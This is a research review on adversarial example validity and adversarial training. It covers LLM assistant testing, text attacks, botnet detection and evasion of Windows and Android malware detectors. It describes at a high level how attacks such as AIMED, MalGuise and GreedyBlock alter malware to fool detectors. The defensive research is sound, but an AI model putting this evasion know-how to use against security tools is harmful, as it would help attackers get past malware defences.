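Very little research on adversarial text, web payloads or malware measures both validity and variety while changing the strictness of the check. The closest recent evidence comes from automated testing of language models, which aims to find many different failures as well as to fool a model as often as possible.

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested car assistants that recommend places to go or control functions such as windows and heating. Their program generates requests from a list of features, such as the type of restaurant and how politely the driver speaks, and searches for combinations that make the assistant fail. A second version also rewards requests that differ from the failures already found. They compared both versions with random requests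 and with a method that systematically covers combinations of features.

The table gives averages over three language models for the two open-source assistants. Coverage and entropy are percentages calculated from samples of equal size.

| Assistant | Method | Failures found | Coverage | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | Search for failures | 136 | 75 | 88 |
| Navigation | Search for varied failures | 91 | 86 | 92 |
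| Navigation | Combinations of features | 48 | 85 | 93 |
| Navigation | Random | 50 | 82 | 92 |
| Car control | Search for failures | 90 | 47 | 80 |
| Car control | Search for varied failures | 50 | 50 | 82 |
| Car control | Combinations of features | 57 | 28 | 64 |
| Car control | Random | 25 | 54 | 84 |

Rewarding variety reduced the number of failures by a third for navigation and by almost half for car control, but a sample of the same size covered more clusters. The number of failures was a poor guide to variety. For car control, covering combinations of features produced more than twice as many failures as random requests did, but achieved only about half the coverage.

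The equal samples do not show which method found the most kinds of failure in total. The plain search found 136 navigation failures, so it may have reached as many clusters overall as the varied search, which found 91. The clusters group requests and answers by similar wording, so one underlying fault could appear in several clusters.

Sorokin and colleagues checked validity much less thoroughly than variety. Two experts reviewed 50 navigation requests and judged 93.5% valid on average, and the rate for car control was 96%. These samples came from the request generator, not from the failures. A run included about 900 tests, so a 6.5% invalid rate would mean about 58 invalid navigation requests. With GPT-4o as the assistant's model, the plain search found only 47 failures per run. There is no evidence that most of those failures were invalid, but a small invalid rate among all requests could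 mean a large one among the failures.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a plan to test validity by measuring how many failures the search finds and how diverse they are, and by checking whether the model responds the same way when a reconstructed real scene replaces the simulated one.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) put more effort into filtering. It altered 100 school maths problems in seven ways, such as paraphrasing them, adding irrelevant sentences or making them unanswerable. Automatic checks accepted 4,473 of 5,673 candidates (79%). These were spread fairly evenly over the seven kinds of change, from 389 unanswerable problems to 818 with altered formatting (normalised entropy 0.99).

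Even so, the checks may have changed the mix of examples. Formatting changes had to pass only a structural check, whereas paraphrases also had to pass two checks by language models. Only 573 paraphrases remained, but without the number of candidates of each kind, it is unclear whether the checks rejected more paraphrases or the generator produced fewer. Golsefid also acknowledges that people have not yet validated a sample of the checks' decisions.

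Research on image classifiers has similar gaps. *DiffGAN* (2024) uses two measures of diversity and says that its validity threshold may remove a few valid images. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) found that automatic checkers accepted 84% of generated inputs, but that the accepted inputs did not always keep their expected label. A varied set of recognisable images can therefore still include some whose expected label is wrong.

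### When a better check would help

Some of the drop in the number of examples under stricter checking is unavoidable. If a review has no valid adversarial example, a correct check rejects every candidate, which lowers the count without losing any valid examples.

A study that requires changes to preserve meaning must also give up those that preserve only the label, however accurate its check is. Researchers can avoid this loss by requiring only what their study needs.

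The rest of the loss comes from the check's mistakes, so a better check can reduce it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on short film reviews, using the small judge instead of the strict encoder threshold yielded more than ten times as many examples that GPT-4 accepted. The judge was trained on GPT-4's ratings, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Similarly, adding an oracle to the cross-site scripting attack lowered its escape rate by only a few percentage points, because the search could find other payloads that passed.

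Checks can be improved without a large model. *AEON* (2022), an automatic filter for language tests, compares the text around each change as well as the whole sentence, so replacing "powerful" with "terrible" greatly changes its score. It also uses a different threshold for each task, from 0.87 for sentiment to 0.91 for deciding whether two sentences are equivalent. People found fewer changed labels among the tests it selected. By contrast, Morris notes that earlier attacks used minimum scores of 0.5 and 0.8 with the same sentence encoder.

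*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) notes that a higher similarity threshold can lower an attack's success rate partly because the search stops after a limited number of rounds. Some of the missing examples may therefore exist but take longer to find.

To tell these causes apart, researchers would need people to label some of the rejected examples as well as the accepted ones. If people also reject nearly all of the examples that the check rejected, the check is mostly removing invalid examples. If they accept many of them, as they probably would have with the comments that the last filter in *TaeBench* discarded, the check is removing valid examples too. Researchers could then sort the wrongly rejected examples by kind of change to see whether the set has lost variety as well as size.

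## Training models on checked and unchecked examples

Researchers also use adversarial examples to make models harder to fool. In adversarial training, a model learns from altered inputs as well as ordinary ones:

1. Take a batch of ordinary training examples with their correct labels.
2. For each example, search the permitted changes for a version that the current model gets badly wrong.
3. Give that version the original's label.
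4. Adjust the model to reduce its errors on both versions.
5. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated model.

In 2023, Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, wrote this as a search for the model settings θ that minimise the following quantity, added up over all training examples:

λ · max L(f(x′, θ), y) + (1 − λ) · L(f(x, θ), y)

Here f is the model, x is an ordinary input, y is its correct label, and L is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The maximum is over all altered versions x′ of x in a permitted set. The weight λ is commonly 0.5, which counts altered and ordinary inputs equally.

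The formula uses the same label y for x and x′, so it assumes that every permitted change preserves the label. Suppose an attack changes "dissatisfied with the movie" to "satisfied with the movie" but the review keeps its negative label in the training data. The model is then trained to classify a positive review as negative. Step 2 makes such mistakes more likely, because an accurate model incurs a large penalty whenever the true label has changed but the recorded one has not.

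Impossible examples cause a different kind of harm. Training on a network record whose total does not match the sum of its parts may waste effort on inputs that no attacker can send. A malicious file that no longer runs may do no harm as a training example, because it is fine for a detector to flag broken malware. But if the altered file looks too much like ordinary software, training on it could make the detector flag harmless programs too.

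### Cheap examples against realistic attacks

Checked examples take longer to make, and step 5 repeatedly requires new ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether unrealistic examples, which are quicker to make, could protect models against realistic attacks.

| Case | Model | Cheap attack (seconds per example) | Realistic attack (seconds per example) |
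| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classification | DistilBERT, a small language model | DeepWordBug (0.15) | TextFooler (0.7) |
| Botnet detection | Neural network | PGD (0.12) | FENCE (0.95) |
| Windows malware | Random forest | PGD (0.002) | AIMED (45.3) |

DeepWordBug misspells words. PGD repeatedly changes a model's input numbers slightly to increase the model's error, without checking whether a real object could have those numbers. FENCE makes similar changes but keeps related features consistent. AIMED alters actual program files and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work.

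The team trained each text model for one round on ordinary texts and four rounds on adversarial examples. The table shows the percentage of texts each model classified correctly, including under PWWS, a second word-replacement attack.

| Texts | Adversarial training | Ordinary texts | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | None | 83.7 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 83.4 | 9.3 | 19.6 |
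| Film reviews | TextFooler | 80.5 | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | None | 81.0 | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 77.1 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 78.5 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| News | None | 89.6 | 16.1 | 32.4 |
| News | DeepWordBug | 89.8 | 17.3 | 39.9 |
| News | TextFooler | 89.9 | 26.1 | 45.7 |

Training on misspellings gave some protection, but training on TextFooler's examples gave more, by as much as 24 percentage points on tweets. Extending the training on misspellings from 5 rounds to 20 did not close the gap. Even after training on TextFooler's examples, the film-review model was wrong on 82% of the reviews that TextFooler attacked. The training's effect on ordinary texts reached almost 4 percentage points for tweets, though Dyrmishi and colleagues call the effect negligible.

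This case does not really compare valid examples with invalid ones. The team called misspellings unrealistic because a proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. Misspelled examples are therefore easy to detect, but that doesn't make them invalid, and they had passed AdvGLUE's human check more often than texts with replaced words. Training on TextFooler's examples may have protected models better just because TextFooler replaces words, as both test attacks do.

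The results also look better than those of Morris and colleagues, who found no significant gain from adding either 7,382 or 825 TextFooler examples to the training data. Here the model was trained on new examples in every round, which may have helped. But each setting has only one reported figure, so some of the gain may be chance variation between training runs.

### Impossible records that gave full protection

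The second case used recorded traffic from three botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The table shows performance on ordinary traffic as AUC, the percentage chance that a model rates a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random normal one (guessing would score 50).

| Botnet | AUC, no adversarial training | AUC, PGD | AUC, FENCE | Detected under FENCE, no adversarial training (%) | Detected under FENCE, either training (%) |
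| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neris | 97.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Rbot | 63.5 | 63.5 | 59.6 | 84.9 | 100 |
| Virut | 80.0 | 78.8 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 100 |

All of FENCE's records obeyed the known rules of network traffic, while none of PGD's did. Yet training on PGD's records protected the model just as well and reduced its ordinary performance less.

The perfect scores need some caution because a model that flagged every record would also detect 100% of attacks. AUC would not reveal this because it measures how a model ranks records, not how many it flags. The false alarm rate at the chosen cut-off would show whether the model was flagging too many harmless records. FENCE's records also satisfied rules about features, but this does not show that the traffic would still do what the botnet's operators wanted.

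### Malware examples that gave none

For malware, the team used 17,584 Windows programs, half of them malicious, and described each by 24,222 features. They made adversarial examples from 1,500 malicious files, added these to the training data, and retrained the model once. They also tested MoEvA2, the rule-based search by Simonetto and colleagues, with and without its rules.

| Examples added | Obeyed the rules (%) | Accuracy on ordinary files (%) | Detected under AIMED (%) | Approximate time for 1,500 examples |
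| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 90.6 | 76.3 | |
| PGD | 0 | 90.6 | 76.8 | 3 seconds |
| MoEvA2, rules off | 2 | 90.7 | 75.4 | Not given |
| MoEvA2, rules on | 100 | 90.6 | 75.8 | 15 hours |
| AIMED | 100 | 91.2 | 95.2 | 19 hours |

Only AIMED's files helped. Making the examples obey the rules made no difference, even though these examples took almost as long to produce as files that had passed a sandbox test. Using 6,000 of the faster-to-make examples instead of 1,500 did not help either.

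Two features of the design favour AIMED. The team tested protection only against AIMED itself, so the 95.2% does not measure how well the model would resist another realistic attack. PGD also needs gradients, which a random forest does not have, so the team computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network, and some of them may never have fooled the forest.

### When cheap examples work

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the three results by how each attack moves an example in feature space (or, for text, in the model's internal representation). They measured the cosine similarity between the cheap and realistic changes to the same input, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. They also measured "aggressiveness", defined as

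distance from the original to the altered example / distance from the original to the nearest real example that the model correctly puts in the attacker's target class.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Protection from cheap examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
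| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

They conclude that unchecked examples help if they are similar to checked ones in direction and aggressiveness and change the same features. The malware result fits this well. But direction and aggressiveness do not explain why protection was full for Neris and only partial for film reviews. The directions were about equally similar in both cases, and the aggressiveness matched much better for the reviews.

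The third condition may explain the botnet result, because PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. For text, the team argues that TextFooler's examples protect better because they are more spread out. But the team's measure of spread adds up distances instead of averaging them, so an attack with more successful examples scores higher even if those examples are no more varied.

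The malware figure of 42.26 is also doubtful. The paper's table gives MoEvA2 an average aggressiveness of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 629, which is impossible for a few thousand distances. The 629 probably belongs to AIMED. If so, a few extreme files may account for most of AIMED's high average.

### Training on edited sandbox reports

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) take the firmer position that adversarial training should use only the changes a real attacker could make, and all of them, because training on other changes can waste effort or even make a model more vulnerable.

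The AutoRobust method was tested on a model that reads sandbox reports as part of a commercial antivirus product. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The program edits reports until the model classifies them as harmless or no permitted edits remain. The model then trains on the edited reports, with their correct labels, alongside the originals. After 15 rounds of this, the researchers trained a new attack program from scratch and tested it on reports held back from training.

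| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 edits (%) | Attack success, up to 2,000 edits (%) | Accuracy on ordinary reports (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversarial training | 73.8 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| Gradient-based changes | 72.2 | 71.8 | 99.1 |
| AutoRobust | 0.0 | 1.6 | 99.1 |

An average report has about 1,000 entries, so these limits are generous. For a second model, which identifies malware families, AutoRobust reduced attack success from almost 100% to at most 0.5%.

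Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a model's probability of being robust is one minus the average reward of the best possible attacker. The attacker's reward is 1 if it evades detection within a fixed number of steps and 0 otherwise. If the best possible attacker averages 0.03, it evades 3% of the time, so the model is robust with probability 0.97. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the reward, and it holds only for a stated set of changes that all preserve function.

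Using the theorem as a guarantee also requires finding the best possible attacker. An attacker that is itself a trained program may miss attacks that exist, so a measured success rate of 0% is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it. Training a new attacker for the final test makes it less likely that the result reflects resistance only to the attacker used in training. But the new attacker was limited to the kinds of edits that the model had already trained on.

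The training altered the programs' reports, not the programs themselves, although the paper's subtitle describes hardening "through the problem space". The edits followed rules about what a changed program could produce. For example, they could add new activity to a report but not remove any, and an edit that renamed a file in one entry had to rename it everywhere else in the report. The team showed that a modified sandbox could make such changes while a program ran, but checked only a few execution traces by hand.

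The team edited reports instead of building and running altered programs to save time. Each round needed between 50,000 and 200,000 modifications, and running a program took 150 seconds. The team estimates that building and running every altered program would have taken about seven years on its equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. It points out that a defender, unlike an attacker, doesn't need a working file, only the features that such a file would produce.

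That shortcut is reasonable if the rules are right, but a handful of traces is weak evidence that they are. The malware also came from only three families, which the team chose because they show their malicious behaviour without an internet connection. Protecting a model might be harder with more varied malware.

### Broken files that worked better

In a 2023 study, Lucas and colleagues made adversarial training practical for detectors that read a program's raw bytes, but it took a lot of computing. Creating one altered file could take from 30 seconds to a few hours. They ran more than 140 programs in parallel on 13 servers, which cut one pass through the training data from several months to between one and ten days. The training reduced one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. Training on random changes of the same types did not help, although those changes were also designed to keep files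 working.

*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested GreedyBlock, a method that needs less computation. It overwrites blocks of a file with bytes that mislead the detector, regardless of whether the file can still run. The next table compares it with the earlier methods. Robustness is 1 minus the success rate of the most successful of seven test attacks, and detection is the share of ordinary malware caught when the detector flags 0.1% of harmless files.

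| Training examples | Robustness | Detection | Computing time (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working files from one attack (IPR) | 0.06 | 0.96 | 341 |
| Working files from three attacks | 0.67 | 0.91 | 173 |
| Broken files, scattered bytes | 0.21 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Broken files, blocks of bytes (GreedyBlock) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 11 |

GreedyBlock was more robust than the models trained on working files, matched the best of them on detection, and used about 6% as much compute as the three-attack version. This is the clearest evidence against the view that only realistic examples give useful protection.

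However, the models differed in more than the validity of their training examples. GreedyBlock models could also train for longer and use dropout, which randomly ignores some inputs during training so that a model does not rely on just a few bytes. The team trained 375 versions and reported the one that did best on the test attacks, using the same 100 malicious files throughout. Picking the best of so many versions tends to exaggerate its advantage. The 11 days also exclude the several months spent attacking all the versions.

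The results still fit the conditions that Dyrmishi and colleagues proposed. Scattered bytes gave little protection, and the team switched to blocks partly because two of the three types of test attack also group misleading bytes together. The files were invalid, but they resembled the real attacks in a way that probably affected the detector.

### Protection against one attack only

Two studies from 2026 tested more carefully whether protection carries over. In one, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) used a Windows malware detector that turns files into images and updates itself every month with newly labelled programs. They trained it either on images altered by PGD or on files altered by MalGuise. The table covers four of the nine versions they tested.

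| Adversarial training | PGD success (%) | MalGuise success (%) | Ordinary malware detected (%) | Hours per update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| PGD, older and newer data | 3.2 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, newer malware only | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, older and newer malware | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

(The PGD column refers to the weaker of two strengths. When the team used the stronger one, the model trained on weak changes was fooled 75.9% of the time.)

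Neither type of training protected against the other attack. It is more worrying for a defender that PGD training failed against MalGuise than the reverse, because PGD's images may not correspond to any working program. MalGuise alters real files, and more than 91% of its files had passed Ling and colleagues' behaviour test.

More realistic examples were not always better, either. Replacing older malware with altered versions reduced MalGuise's success by only another 2 points, but it more than halved the detection of ordinary malware and took 24 times as long. Removing the originals, instead of keeping them alongside the altered files, probably explains much of the drop in detection.

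The measured benefits are also somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues attacked only files that all nine versions could detect, so that every version was tested on the same files. In some months this left fewer than 100 files, and these were probably the easiest to detect.

The other study, *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), compared two sets of examples that should both be valid, each made by an attack that adds code from harmless Android apps to malicious ones. APG, the older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, always makes the change that looks best at each step. REPLICANT learns by trial and error and so tries a wider range of combinations. The table gives average attack success rates over seven detectors after 15 rounds of training.

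| Trained on | REPLICANT success (%) | APG success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REPLICANT's examples | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| APG's examples | 62.4 | 35.6 |

McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. The pattern in the averages did not hold for two of the seven detectors, which APG's own examples protected slightly better against APG. They also assume that added code leaves an app working. When the *DroidBreaker* team ran apps that Pierazzi and colleagues' software had altered in this way, many failed even after repairs.

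Training on varied examples did not protect the detectors against new kinds of change. In a second experiment, the defender trained on only half of the available changes. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, but 91.3% when it could use all of them. Against detectors trained on APG's examples, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

Training also made the detectors worse on ordinary apps in the first month. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 with REPLICANT's examples and to 77.3 with APG's. Over three years, both sets of trained detectors did slightly better than the originals, perhaps because the altered malware prepared them somewhat for later variants.

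Regular updates can undo the protection too. Updating the trained detectors with only new apps raised a fixed attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 19.4% over the three years. Including adversarial examples in the updates kept the rate at 0.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary apps.

### How realistic the examples need to be

Training on unrealistic examples was worthwhile for botnet traffic and raw-byte detectors. But training on easily made examples failed to protect models against AIMED, the edited sandbox reports and MalGuise. In all three cases, those examples came from general methods designed with little or no regard for what the attacker could change. The training examples' resemblance to the expected attack therefore seems to explain the results better than validity alone.

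Valid examples have an advantage because they change features only in ways that real objects allow. Passing a set of rules is not enough, as the MoEvA2 result showed, and valid examples are not enough either if they are too alike. Text examples also need checking because an edit can change the correct label, and training on the old label then teaches the model something false. None of the text experiments here measured how much damage such labels do.

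Defenders can test whether quickly made examples are likely to help before choosing which kind to train on. At AIMED's speed, making 100 realistic examples would take about 75 minutes, and 100 would be enough for a first comparison of how the two kinds change the features. A more direct test would be to train a model on the quickly made examples and attack it with the realistic ones.

That test should include an attack that played no part in training and a limit on false alarms. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that scores Android malware detectors separately on feature-space and problem-space attacks, and admits only detectors that flag at most 1% of harmless apps. The limit excludes detectors that resist attacks by flagging almost every app.

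It is still unclear how much a validity check adds when everything else stays the same. The studies above compared different attacks or training methods, so they cannot separate the effect of validity from the effects of variety and resemblance. To isolate the effect of validity, researchers could take one attack, sort its files by whether they pass a test run, and train one model on files that pass and another on an equal number that fail.
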